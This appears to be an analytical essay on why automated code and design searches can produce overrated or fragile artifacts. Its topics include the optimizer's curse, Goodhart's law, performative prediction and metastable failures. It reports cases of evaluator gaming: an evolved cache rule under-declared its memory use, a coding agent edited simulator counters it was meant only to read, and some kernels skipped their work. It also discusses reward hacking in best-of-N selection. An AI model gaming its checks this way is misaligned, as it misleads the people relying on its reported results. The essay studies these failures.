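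Meta's search is similar, and it requires identical output, the same sort of check that failed at Sakana. The two differ in how well the check works, so it matters that Meta also measured whole models. A kernel that skips its work can look extremely fast when tested alone, but an advertising model that depends on it would probably start to give visibly bad results.

### What reading the code revealed

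For the pilot studies in *VULCAN* (2027), Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues went beyond remeasuring the winners and inspected their code. They were looking for better rules for choosing what to discard when a cache, which keeps copies of recently used data, is full. A good rule keeps the data that will be requested again. The evaluator was a simulator that replayed recorded disk requests from ten cloud customers.

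After 50 rounds, the highest-scoring rule had a declared overhead of 16 bytes of bookkeeping per stored item but used up to 40. The simulator used the declared figure to decide whether another item would fit, so it let in too many, and a fuller cache answers more requests. The excess is larger when items are small. In a one-million-byte cache with 100-byte items, the simulator would accept about 8,600 items when only about 7,100 fit. With 4,000-byte items, the excess would be well under 1%.

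After Dwivedula and colleagues corrected the bookkeeping by hand, the best rule improved on the simplest method, which discards the oldest item first, by between 1.2% and 13.66%. Several human-designed rules do about as well. The search had therefore found a useful rule, but its original score was too high. On a real server, the missing memory would also have to come from somewhere, perhaps from other programs on the same machine, and the simulator applied no penalty for that.

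The language model may have miscounted by accident rather than tried to cheat. A mistake that raises a candidate's score helps it win, while one that lowers the score gets it discarded, so selection favours mistakes that raise scores even if the language model makes both kinds equally often.

The researchers also ran a coding agent on the task ten times, and it could inspect and edit the simulator's code. Four of the ten resulting rules altered internal counters that they were only supposed to read. One could release the same memory twice (a "double-free" bug), which can crash a program or corrupt its data. Testing never triggered the bug, so it didn't affect the rule's score.

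More testing would have caught that bug only if one of the new tests triggered it. A production server handling millions of requests a day is quite likely to trigger it eventually. *Let the Barbarians In* mentions similar memory errors in long programs for controlling network traffic, so the bug was probably not an isolated case, but ten runs are far too few to estimate how common such bugs are.

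Narrowing the search avoids these faults but limits the improvement. In a further experiment, an ordinary rule picked eight items and the evolved code only chose which of the eight to discard. The code could no longer touch the simulator, and Dwivedula and colleagues found no memory errors. The best such rule beat the discard-the-oldest method by 0.05% to 7.76%, only slightly more than the 0.04% to 7.53% achieved by the standard rule of discarding whatever has gone unused longest. Vulcan itself uses a restricted programming language to allow more freedom without the memory errors.

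### Chip layout and the disputed proxy

In most of these cases, somebody could measure the real quantity within hours or days. Chip layout is slower and more expensive to judge, and researchers have argued for years about whether the quick score Google used is any good.

In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described a system that learns where to put the large blocks of a chip. The system, later named AlphaChip by Google, uses reinforcement learning and no language model. Running the full design software on every attempt would take far too long, so the system tries to minimise a proxy cost, a weighted sum of estimated wire length, wire congestion and component density. The designers ultimately care whether the chip runs fast enough and how much power and area it uses.

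Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego rebuilt the system from the published code and description. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), they reported that the proxy cost, which the search was designed to reduce, was a poor guide to the quality of the completed layouts, and that older methods often did as well or better.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego group had not trained the system on earlier chips first, had given it far less computing power and had stopped training too early. They also argued that a proxy can be useful even if it correlates only weakly with the final result, and pointed out that Google had used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of TPUs.

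The objections about training are serious, but they mainly concern how well the system minimises the proxy cost, not whether a low proxy cost predicts a good chip. The TPUs are better evidence on that, since Google would be unlikely to keep using layouts that made its chips worse. But engineers and commercial design software worked on those layouts before manufacture, and only layouts that passed their checks became chips. The chips therefore can't show how often a bad layout had a lower proxy cost than a good one.

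Part of the disagreement may be statistical. A proxy that separates terrible layouts from decent ones can still correlate weakly with quality when every layout in the comparison is decent. That would partly excuse the weak correlation, but a search soon reaches the point where all its leading candidates are decent, and the proxy must then rank them. Outsiders can't test this on the TPUs because Google keeps the designs confidential.

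### Failed transfer, exploited scorer, latent defect

A disappointing or dangerous artifact may have any of several faults, and the test that reveals one can miss another.

In a **failed transfer**, the score was accurate for the evaluator's inputs but not for the workload on which people used the artifact. AI-PROPELLER's Clang rule, for example, did speed up Clang. Finding this fault requires measuring the same quantity on the new workload, preferably before release.

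With an **exploited scorer**, the score was wrong from the start. The cache rule's hit rate was inflated even on the recordings used in the search, so a second simulator that also accepted the claimed memory without checking it would have repeated the error on new recordings. The remedy is to calculate the score independently or to read the code. Besides underperformance, an exploited scorer can cause side effects, such as a cache taking memory that other programs need.

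An artifact with a **latent defect** may still have an accurate score. The rule with the double-free bug might have matched its simulated performance for months and then crashed the server. Measuring its hit rate again would have made it look more trustworthy. Finding such a defect requires careful code review or a proof that covers every input. Using a language that prevents this type of bug avoids the problem.

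One artifact can have more than one of these faults. If its critics are right, AlphaChip has a different problem, because its scorer correctly calculates the measure its designers chose, but that measure is the wrong one.

### Why failures are hard to count

We can't tell from the published record what share of released artifacts have one of these faults. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius quote 16 organisations that have used AlphaEvolve, and all of them are pleased. The only failures in their accounts are of earlier methods, such as the chemical company BASF's previous attempts to model its supply network. This is normal for a product launch, but readers learn nothing about any customers who got no improvement or withdrew a rule after a week.

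Companies also tend to quote their best numbers. The advertising group WPP says AlphaEvolve improved its predictions by 5–10%, depending on the use, while Novikov and colleagues give the gain as 10%. The 17-fold speedup reported in *KernelEvolve* is a maximum, not an average.

Academic papers have a different bias. Dwivedula and colleagues were proposing a safer search method, so they had good reason to look for faults in the usual one, and they looked much harder than a satisfied user would. Their results prove that flawed candidates can get top scores, but not how many would get past a company's reviewers, because nobody deployed these candidates.

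Some researchers publish unflattering results. Mamatha Ananda and colleagues reported the failure on Search, and Chen and colleagues reported other runs besides the one that gained 0.61%. But to estimate a failure rate, we would need to know how many searches a company ran, how many winners its engineers rejected and how many it later withdrew. Neither Google nor Meta has published those numbers. Sakana's mistake came to light quickly because the company had released its kernels for anyone to run, which is not possible with a circuit inside a TPU.

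## Why can harder search make an omission in the scorer more costly?

The cache rule that under-reported its memory won partly because its score was wrong in its favour. This is true of most winners to some extent. Even with a fair evaluator, the highest-scoring candidate tends to be overrated, and the overestimate grows as the search tries more candidates. A larger overestimate doesn't make the winner worse, though. Harder search does damage only when the omitted effects are related to the score in particular ways.

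### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a company estimates the value of three projects that are all worth nothing. Its estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero. If it picks the project with the highest estimate, that estimate will on average be 0.85 standard deviations too high. With 30 projects, the gap is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that anyone who chooses this way should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased. Choosing the highest estimate creates the bias, because an overestimated option is more likely to be picked.

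In most searches the candidates differ in quality, so a high score is also evidence of a good candidate. Suppose a candidate's score is V + e, where V is its true value and e is the error, and that V and e are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Since value and error vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any given score.

| Candidates tried | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value | Disappointment |
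|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

As the number of candidates rises from 10 to 1,000, the disappointment more than doubles, but so does the true value of the winner. A company that tried 1,000 candidates would therefore miss its forecast by more than one that tried 10, but would still be better off.

Each further improvement would also require a larger increase in the number of candidates. The expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution grows roughly like √(2 ln N), a standard result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to study this kind of selection. Going from 1,000 candidates to a million would add only about 1.15 to the winner's true value.

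Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with what was already known about the likely range of values, which pulls high estimates down. In the example above, this means halving every score. The forecast is then right on average, but the same candidate wins. The correction changes the choice only if some scores are less reliable than others, for instance because the evaluator timed some programs twice and others fifty times. After correcting an error in their original simulations, Smith and Winkler (2007) still found that disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart.

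*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the curse in a loop similar to AlphaEvolve's but simpler. A language model repeatedly wrote four new versions of its own instructions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test questions. With 16 test questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on them than on 600 questions the loop had never used. With 256 test questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

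Most rewrites after the first made the instructions worse, and a noisy test lets some of those through. A change that lowers performance by one standard deviation of the measurement noise will look like an improvement about 16% of the time, and when it does, the measured gain will average about half a standard deviation. If every proposed change were slightly harmful, a loop that tested each round on fresh questions would make the instructions steadily worse while measuring a gain at every step, and trying more proposals per round would speed up the decline. Hu and Tang saw a decline in their exploratory runs but not in their preregistered experiments.

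Measuring again on new data is a good remedy for this kind of error. Hu and Tang removed the average bias by testing the first and last versions on 64 unused questions, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Google similarly tested its scheduling rule on recent workloads that the search had not used.

### Omissions are not noise

A second measurement does nothing for an omission, such as the traffic that the bakery's van holds up.

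Suppose a candidate's true value is its score minus z, a harm that the scorer omits. If z is unrelated to the score among the candidates the search tries, the winner's z is a random draw, so its expected value is the average z whether the search tries ten candidates or ten million.

If z, the harm the scorer omits, tends to rise with the score, the search favors candidates with more of it, even though the search doesn't represent it. With normal distributions and a correlation of 0.3, z averages 0.46 standard deviations above its mean for the highest-scoring of 10 candidates and 0.97 above for the highest-scoring of 1,000. Someone looking at only a handful of candidates would probably not notice a correlation this modest.

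Even so, more search may still be worthwhile. Suppose each extra point of score brings the same amount of extra harm that the scorer omits. If that harm is worth less than a point, trying more candidates always helps on average. If it is worth more than a point, selection makes results worse from the second candidate onwards, and testing a few winners would probably reveal the problem. The worrying case is a search that helps at first and makes results worse later, which requires the omitted harm to grow faster than the score.

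### Goodhart's law and the turning point

The usual name for this problem is Goodhart's law, after a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. Keith Hoskin reworded it, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the version people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

That wording covers outcomes of very different seriousness, which *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) defines separately. In the benign form, the score stops distinguishing between the top candidates, but their true value keeps rising as the selection threshold rises. The example with V and e is benign. In the weak form, the true value gets stuck below its maximum, and in the strong form, it falls to its minimum.

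Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that, with normal distributions, the correlation between score and true value among selected candidates shrinks towards zero as selection gets stricter. This result is consistent with the statistical explanation for the weak correlation in the AlphaChip dispute.

The database whose rules decide when to merge files can illustrate the strong form. Let x be how long a rule delays merging. The evaluator counts only the writing saved, so the score is x. The delay also slows every read, by an amount that grows with the square of x, so the true value is x − x²/10. (These numbers are invented, and nothing suggests that Google's evaluator had this gap.) The true value peaks at 2.5 when x is 5, returns to zero when x is 10, and is negative after that.

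How far the search goes depends on how many candidates it tries. Suppose their delays follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so that long delays are rare but possible. The last column shows the same search in a database that forces a merge whenever the delay reaches 4:

| Candidates tried | Winner's expected score | Expected true value | Expected true value with x capped at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
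| 10 | 2.93 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 5.19 | 2.33 | 2.38 |
| 1,000 | 7.49 | 1.72 | 2.40 |
| 10,000 | 9.79 | 0.04 | 2.40 |
| 100,000 | 12.09 | −2.69 | 2.40 |

Without the cap, the score rises in every row while the true value peaks at around 100 candidates. A team that tested its method with 100 candidates and then ran a bigger search would get a higher score and a worse database. With the cap, the extra search would make the database neither better nor worse.

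The cap works even though the evaluator still ignores reading, but someone must know roughly where the slowdown starts to outweigh the benefit. A cap at 12 would let a hard search settle at a true value of −2.4.

The same pattern occurs in best-of-N selection, which produces N independent candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives a theorem, stated for any bounded true value, that the winner's expected true value changes direction at most once as N grows. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) later gives a more careful bound, based on the curve of average true value against a candidate's position when ranked by score. As N grows, the winner's expected true value changes direction at most as many times as that curve does. This guarantees at most one change only if the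 curve changes direction at most once.

Gui and colleagues also show why average accuracy is a poor measure of a scorer. The result of a search over N candidates depends mainly on the top 1/N of the scorer's ranking. When N is 64, the winner comes from the top 1% nearly half the time, so a scorer could be right about the other 99% and still make a large search useless. A small trial would be unlikely to expose this problem, since the highest-scoring of 10 candidates comes from the top 1% only about one time in ten.

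The same arithmetic applies to a single rare flaw. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, whether best-of-N finds an exploit depends on how often the generator produces it and how many candidates are drawn. If one candidate in 10,000 contains a trick that fools the evaluator, a search of 100 candidates has a 1% chance of finding it. With 6,000 candidates, about what Klarna tried, the chance is 45%.

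AlphaEvolve doesn't draw its candidates independently, so none of these figures applies to it exactly. It builds on earlier high-scoring candidates, so one that has half of a trick may become the parent of one that has all of it, provided the half already raises the score. This kind of search can probably reach higher in the ranking than independent draws would with the same number of candidates.

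### When a score leaves out something people value

The database example assumed that the omitted cost accelerates. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, derive a similar result from more general assumptions. In their model, the world has L attributes that people value, and more of each is better. A resource constraint means that once the resources are fully used, raising one attribute requires lowering another. An optimiser changes the world step by step to increase a score that depends on only some of the attributes, until the score is as high as the constraint allows.

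The first proof shows that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it a little, put the freed resources into a scored attribute and raise the score, so the process would not have settled.

That outcome may be acceptable if the minimum isn't very bad. The main theorem concerns when it becomes terrible. Choose any level of overall value, however low. The optimiser will eventually drive the world below that level if two conditions hold:

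- Pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, even if the other attributes improve as a result. (Formally, the feasible states above any given level of value form a compact set.)
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The result doesn't depend on the optimiser's method or on which attributes the designer left out. The first condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. The hundredth unit of a scored attribute is worth little, but producing it takes resources from an attribute that has become scarce.

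Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. People value its advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the designers score only the first two because they are easier to measure. Total value rises, levels off and then falls. In this example, the same happens whichever two attributes the designers score.

Google's scheduling rule leaves out things that Google values, such as network load and electricity. Some of them share resources with packing, since a machine kept empty to save power can't run jobs. But the rule's measured benefit came from capacity that would otherwise have been stranded, and using that capacity needn't reduce anything else Google values. This is consistent with the model, in which an optimiser can make gains without sacrificing anything else until it reaches the resource limit.

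AlphaEvolve clearly doesn't meet the assumption that the optimiser pushes the score as high as the world allows. It searched for a ranking function, which can only choose among machines that Borg has already accepted. It could not hire staff, rewire the network or refuse jobs to improve the packing figures. Its search also ended. The condition on how far an omitted attribute can fall is harder to assess. A network link's speed can't fall below zero, but a stopped link would still be a serious problem for anyone who depended on it.

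The theorem is therefore a poor predictor for the scheduler as a whole. The two-line proof is still useful on a smaller scale, because the search will trade an omitted attribute for a higher score wherever it can, if it runs long enough to find the trade. The theorem also assumes that nobody corrects the score along the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can avoid the loss by holding the omitted attributes constant or by updating the score often enough.

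### Rare but enormous errors

In the example with V and e, extreme errors were as rare as extreme values, so a very high score usually meant a good candidate. Some errors instead follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large values are rare but much more common than under a normal or exponential distribution. The sizes of financial losses are a standard example of a heavy-tailed distribution.

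In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove two theorems about keeping only candidates that score above a threshold, when the error in the score is independent of the true value. If the error has light enough tails and the true value has no upper limit, raising the threshold raises the expected true value without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has much lighter tails, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected true value back to that of an average candidate.

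A huge score can come from an excellent candidate or a huge error. When errors are heavy-tailed, a huge error is far more likely, and the score then gives almost no information about the candidate's quality, so the search loses all its benefit. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for this, because the result is no worse than picking a candidate at random, though the word might be fair for a company that had paid for the search and trusted the score.

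Whether harder search helps depends on how the tail of the true value compares with the tail of the error. *Take Goodhart Seriously*, a 2025 paper on the limits of optimisation, reports that selection remains useful when the true value has the heavier tail. If real breakthroughs are more common than enormous mistakes, the top-scoring candidate is probably a breakthrough.

Gui and colleagues fill in the cases between these extremes for a true value that has an upper limit and an error independent of it:

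| Distribution of the error | Expected true value of the winner as N grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Keeps rising towards the maximum |
| Laplace (a sharper peak and somewhat heavier tails) | Levels off between the average and the maximum |
| Student's t or another heavy-tailed distribution | Rises, then returns to the average |

In simulations with up to 512 candidates, the true value declined as predicted when the errors had the heaviest tails. With less heavy tails, it was still rising at 512, although the theorem guarantees that it eventually falls. A search that has improved with every increase in budget so far may therefore not have reached the point where the true value starts to fall.

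Which case applies depends partly on whether the score has an upper limit. A cache's hit rate can't exceed 100%, which limits how much an error can inflate it. A kernel's speedup is a ratio with no obvious limit, and a kernel that skips its work may seem hundreds of times faster than one that does it. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the problem they describe, but this works in training, where the size of the reward matters. A search that keeps the top candidate uses only the order of the scores, so taking logarithms or squeezing all speedups into the range from 0 to 1 would leave the kernel that skips its work in first place. The evaluator has to reject implausible results or check them separately.

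Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models (language models trained to rate text) gave to tens of thousands of samples. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, yet earlier experiments had found that optimising hard against reward models reduces true quality. They attribute this to errors that are not independent of quality.

The reassuring theorems depend heavily on the error being independent of the true value, V. Suppose V is standard normal, and the error is zero except for ordinary candidates, those with V between −1 and 1, for whom it is normal with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality, and its tails are light. Even so, nearly all the highest scores will belong to ordinary candidates with large positive errors. As the score threshold rises, the expected true value tends to 1, because a normal error still favours the best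 of the ordinary candidates. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but their point stands, because with an independent normal error the expected true value would have risen without limit.

If the scorer's error varies most among bad candidates, selecting the top scorer can do worse than choosing at random. Gui and colleagues prove that with normal errors, the winner's expected true value approaches the quality level where the error varies most. In one of their simulations, the winner's expected true value fell below that of a random candidate. In another simulation where selection failed, the scorer still ranked 83% of pairs correctly. In practice, bad programs may well have less predictable scores than good ones, since an evaluator tends to misjudge programs that skip steps or corrupt memory.

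Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a rule of thumb for when this starts to matter. They divide candidates into correct and incorrect ones and treat the search as a contest between the best-scoring candidate of each kind. If correct candidates score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, a small search favours the correct and a large one favours the incorrect. With normally distributed scores, the balance shifts at roughly

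N = exp(d² / 2s²)

where d is the difference between the two averages and s is the difference between the two standard deviations. If d is 1 and s is 0.5, the shift comes at about 7 candidates. If s is 0.25, it comes at about 3,000, so a trial with 100 candidates would give no warning. The formula is only an approximation, and it ignores how common correct candidates are. Faulty kernels might fit this pattern if most of them are slow but a few skip the work.

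Evidence from real scorers is more encouraging. Gui and colleagues tested learned reward models on public collections of 32 answers per question. Declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. AlphaEvolve also writes code, but its evaluators usually run the code instead of using a model to rate it, and its searches cover far more than 32 candidates.

### Designs tuned to expected conditions

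A score can be accurate on the evaluator's inputs and still lead to a fragile design. According to *Re-inventing Willis*, the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle introduced the idea of highly optimized tolerance in 1999. The term describes systems that cope very well with the disturbances they were designed for and very badly with others.

Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, model a forest as a 32-by-32 grid. Each square holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one square, with some squares more likely than others, and burns every tree connected to the one it hits. The yield is the share of the grid that still has trees afterwards, averaged over all the places the spark could land. An algorithm plants one tree at a time, always where a new tree most improves the yield.

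The algorithm produces a forest with a yield above 0.9, far higher than that of a random forest. It leaves rows of empty squares as firebreaks, placing them closer together where sparks are more common. If a single tree grows in a firebreak, fire spreads through it into the next block. If sparks start to land evenly across the grid, they often hit the large blocks that the algorithm left unprotected.

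In a smaller example, two strips have 100 trees each, and there is enough money for four firebreaks. The breaks divide the strips into equal blocks, and a spark burns the whole block it lands in. If nine sparks in ten land on the left strip, the best plan is three breaks on the left and one on the right. This gives blocks of 25 and 50 trees and an average loss of 27.5 trees per spark, compared with 33.3 for two breaks on each strip. If the weather changes and nine sparks in ten land on the right, the optimised plan loses 47.5 trees per spark, while the even plan still loses 33.3.

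The pattern of past sparks corresponds to the evaluator's inputs. Protecting the right-hand strip takes resources and adds very little to the score, so a thorough search removes that protection, whereas a less thorough designer might have left it in. The rules for admitting requests to a graphics processor, which did badly when a stream ended early, had much the same weakness.

Carlson and Doyle also argue that the frequency of large failures in optimised systems naturally follows a power law. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that they had to assume other power laws to derive this one. The fragility of optimised systems doesn't depend on that derivation. Carlson and Doyle mention a simple remedy, which is to accept less than the peak yield in exchange for protection against other disturbances. A search that scores only the yield gives no credit for that protection.

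### Random, extreme or capped

If an omitted effect is unrelated to the score among the candidates the search can reach, it stays random, and harder search would not make it worse. For example, the scheduling rule might place slightly more jobs on one power supply than another for reasons unrelated to packing. A random effect can still be large. The search selects a single rule, and if that rule happens to have a harmful effect, a company that uses it on every machine will have the same problem on all of them at once.

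A harmful side effect that the scorer omits becomes extreme when the search can keep making a change that increases both the side effect and the score. The result is net harm if the side effect eventually grows faster than the benefit. Google's rule favours the emptiest of the well-matched machines, and the search presumably kept that preference because it helped with packing. Any effect on electricity use is therefore unlikely to be random, though its size depends on the rest of Borg.

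An effect is capped when something outside the score stops it from moving further, such as a physical limit, a check that rejects candidates, or a restriction on what the artifact can do, like the forced merge in the database. Limiting the score alone isn't enough. If the evaluator awarded at most 4 points for delay, rules with x at 4 and at 40 would tie, and the search could return either.

Engineers can often check before release whether an omitted effect grows with the score, if they have thought of the effect and can measure it. A finished search leaves hundreds or thousands of scored candidates. Engineers can run some from the bottom, middle and top of the ranking and check whether, for example, network traffic or power use rises with the score. If it stays flat, that suggests the effect is unrelated to the score. If it rises more steeply near the top, that is a reason to stop the search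 earlier or add a cap. This test can't show what a larger search would do, because it only covers candidates already found.

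## How does the world respond once the artifact is running?

Once a new rule is running, users adapt to it, its owners find uses for the capacity it frees, and other programs come to depend on it. An evaluator that replays old records cannot capture these responses because the records predate the rule. The arithmetic of harder search also left them out, since it treated each candidate's side effects as fixed.

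### When a simulator's records go stale

A prediction is performative if it changes the thing it predicts. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that leads to drastic public health measures and then looks wrong because the measures worked. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses the example of credit scoring, where customers change their finances to get a better score and the model stops working.

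Perdomo and colleagues defined the problem formally in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Let θ be the chosen model or rule, and let D(θ) be the distribution of the data that people generate once θ is in use. Ordinary evaluation assumes that D is the same whatever θ is. If it isn't, "best" can mean two things:

- θ is performatively stable if no alternative would do better on D(θ), the data that θ produces. A company that repeats its search on fresh records will get θ again.
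- θ is performatively optimal if it does at least as well on its own data as any alternative would do on the data that the alternative would produce.

Neither property implies the other. For example, every job in a hypothetical data centre needs 8 GB of memory, but users aren't sure of that and request 10 GB. The current rule, A, reserves the full request. A search finds rule B, which reserves 80% of each request and so fits every job in last month's records exactly. After the company switches to B, users notice that they no longer get the margin they asked for and start requesting 15 GB to be safe.

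| Memory wasted per job | On the old requests (10 GB) | On the new requests (15 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A reserves the full request | 2 GB | 7 GB |
| Rule B reserves 80% of it | 0 GB | 4 GB |

The simulator predicted that waste would fall from 2 GB to zero, but it doubled to 4 GB. If the company now compares the rules on its new records, B again comes out ahead, with 4 GB of waste to A's 7 GB. The company would therefore keep B, although it was better off with A. It would have to go back to A and wait for users to trust the scheduler again to discover this from data. If the search could choose any percentage, the new records would lead it to cut the reservation to 53%, and users would probably ask for still more.

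Users will adapt to a scheduling rule only if they notice its effects and gain something by changing their requests. AlphaEvolve's rule affects which machine runs a job, and most users would never see that, so a large change in their requests seems unlikely. A scheduler can also reserve memory according to each job's measured use, which makes it pointless to request more than the job needs.

Researchers have found ways to reach a stable choice with less disruption. According to *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, releasing updates too eagerly can prevent the process from settling. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the definition of stability to mixtures, in which an institution chooses at random among several models. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives a method that finds stable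 points with exponentially fewer releases than earlier work required, which matters because every release affects real users. But such a method could still settle on rule B.

A scheduler can also make the records used to select it out of date, even if users don't respond to it. Google selected AlphaEvolve's rule using snapshots of machines that the old rule had filled. After release, the new rule had to work with machines it had filled itself.

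Ling and colleagues describe how this can go wrong in the first version of Google's lifetime-based scheduling, which tries to put a new virtual machine on a host whose other virtual machines will finish at a similar time or later. If one of them outlives its prediction, the host's expected finishing time moves back. The scheduler then places more long-lived virtual machines there, which may also overrun, and the host may never become empty.

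A simulator that runs forward in time can reproduce this loop. Ling and colleagues' simulator feeds recorded virtual machine starts and exits through the production scheduling code, so early placements affect later ones. It still assumes that customers would have started and stopped the same virtual machines under any policy. That assumption seems to have been good enough for this scheduler, since measurements from the fleet-wide release agreed with the simulations. The measurements showed an increase of 4 percentage points in empty hosts for one family of virtual machines.

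### Rebound: where the freed capacity goes

The owner of a more efficient system can keep the savings or spend them on more use. Rebound is the part of an efficiency gain that extra use consumes. Suppose a new rule cuts the electricity per job by 10%, and cheaper computing leads people to run 4% more jobs. Total electricity use is then 0.90 × 1.04 = 0.936 of what it was, so the saving is 6.4% instead of 10%. If the number of jobs rose by more than about 11%, total use would go up.

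Google has described its scheduling gain as a way to run more tasks on the same machines. If it uses all the recovered capacity for new tasks, electricity use in its existing buildings probably rises slightly, because a busy processor draws more power than an idle one. Google may still use less electricity overall than it would have without the rule, since it might have bought more machines to run those tasks.

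Google can put the hosts that lifetime-based scheduling leaves empty into low-power mode, which saves electricity directly, but it also moves some of them to pools that need more capacity.

The size of the rebound depends on unmet demand. A company with a long queue of work will fill any capacity it recovers, while one whose customers already have all the computing they want can turn machines off. The extra work also has value, so rebound is a loss only to someone who wanted the saving for another purpose, such as reducing emissions or keeping capacity in reserve.

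### Metastable failure and spare capacity

Reserve capacity matters most when something goes wrong. A metastable failure begins with a brief trigger, such as a surge in traffic, and continues after the trigger ends because a feedback loop keeps the system overloaded. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced a general framework for these failures. The engineer Marc Brooker (2021) notes, though, that similar problems were already well known in control systems, health care and operations research.

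Retries are the most common cause of the loop. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulate a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. If a client gets no answer within 5 seconds, it resends the request, up to five times. The researchers raise the traffic to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then return it to 5.

The maximum length of the server's queue determined whether it recovered. A request joining a full queue of 150 waits 15 seconds, so clients give up and resend long before the server reaches their requests. The server then spends its time on requests that clients have already abandoned. Clients can send each request six times, turning five new requests a second into 30, which is three times what the server can handle. In the simulation, the server was still stuck half an hour after the surge. When the queue could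 hold only 35 requests, none waited much longer than 3.5 seconds, and the server recovered.

At normal traffic, the queue would almost never reach 35, so an evaluator that replayed an ordinary week would give the two settings nearly the same score. If the week included very short bursts, the longer queue might score higher because it turns fewer requests away.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, explain how efficiency brings a system closer to metastable failure. Suppose a database can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the system can support 3,000 requests a second, but if the cache fails, the database receives ten times its capacity. If a search finds a cache rule that answers 95%, the operator could double the traffic to 6,000, and a cache failure would then send the database 20 times its capacity. The increased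 risk comes from the operator's decision to add traffic. At 3,000 requests a second, the new rule would leave the database at half load and make the system safer than before.

They also prove a simple condition for safety. A system always recovers once the trigger ends if

normal load < normal capacity / (wL × wC)

where wL is the most that feedback can multiply the load and wC is the most that it can divide the capacity. If clients retry at most twice, wL is 3, so with no loss of capacity the system is safe below a third of full load. Few companies would leave two thirds of their machines idle. Above the threshold, a system may still recover, as the server with the short queue did, but the result depends on the size and length of the trigger.

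By this measure, a gain as small as that from AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule makes little difference. A second result guarantees recovery if feedback during the trigger multiplies the overload by less than capacity divided by load. If a cluster that is 80% busy fills a recovered 0.7% of its capacity with new work, that ratio falls from 1.25 to 1.24. Some of the recovered capacity may also have been useful while it was "stranded", since spare processor time on a machine with no free memory can still help the jobs already running there through a busy spell. Ling and colleagues report that Borg keeps a small fraction of hosts in reserve for maintenance and hardware failures, so better packing can't use up all the slack.

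### What the recorded incidents involved

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 failures that were, or plausibly were, metastable, then added one from inside Twitter. Metastable failures accounted for at least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in the preceding decade. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes such failures as rare overall but surprisingly common in widely reported cloud outages.

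Engineers' mistakes, including faulty configurations and undetected bugs, accounted for about 45% of the triggers, and about 35% of incidents involved a surge in load. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. The Twitter failure began during a load test on a busy day. Longer queues used more memory, so the service spent more time clearing it. This slowed the service's work and made the queues even longer. By contrast, a database cluster that normally ran at 10–30% of capacity recovered on its own from a severe trigger.

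The researchers trace none of these incidents to a search-selected artifact. This is weak evidence that such artifacts are safe, because the dated incidents run from 2011 to 2021, before AlphaEvolve existed.

A later outage at AWS followed the same pattern. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the October 2025 outage began with a timing bug in the software that maintains network addresses for one of its databases. AWS restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., but by then many servers had lost their "leases" with the program that manages them, which depended on the database. The program tried to renew all the leases at once, took so long that the attempts expired, and queued them again, which AWS calls "congestive collapse". Engineers had no established procedure for this. They limited incoming work and restarted parts of the program, which regained all its leases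 only at 5:28 a.m. AWS doesn't attribute the bug to automated search either.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that metastable failures come from components that each work properly alone. Retrying lost messages is sensible, and so is having a server answer every message, but the two together can keep a system overloaded. An evaluator that tests one component in isolation would therefore miss the problem.

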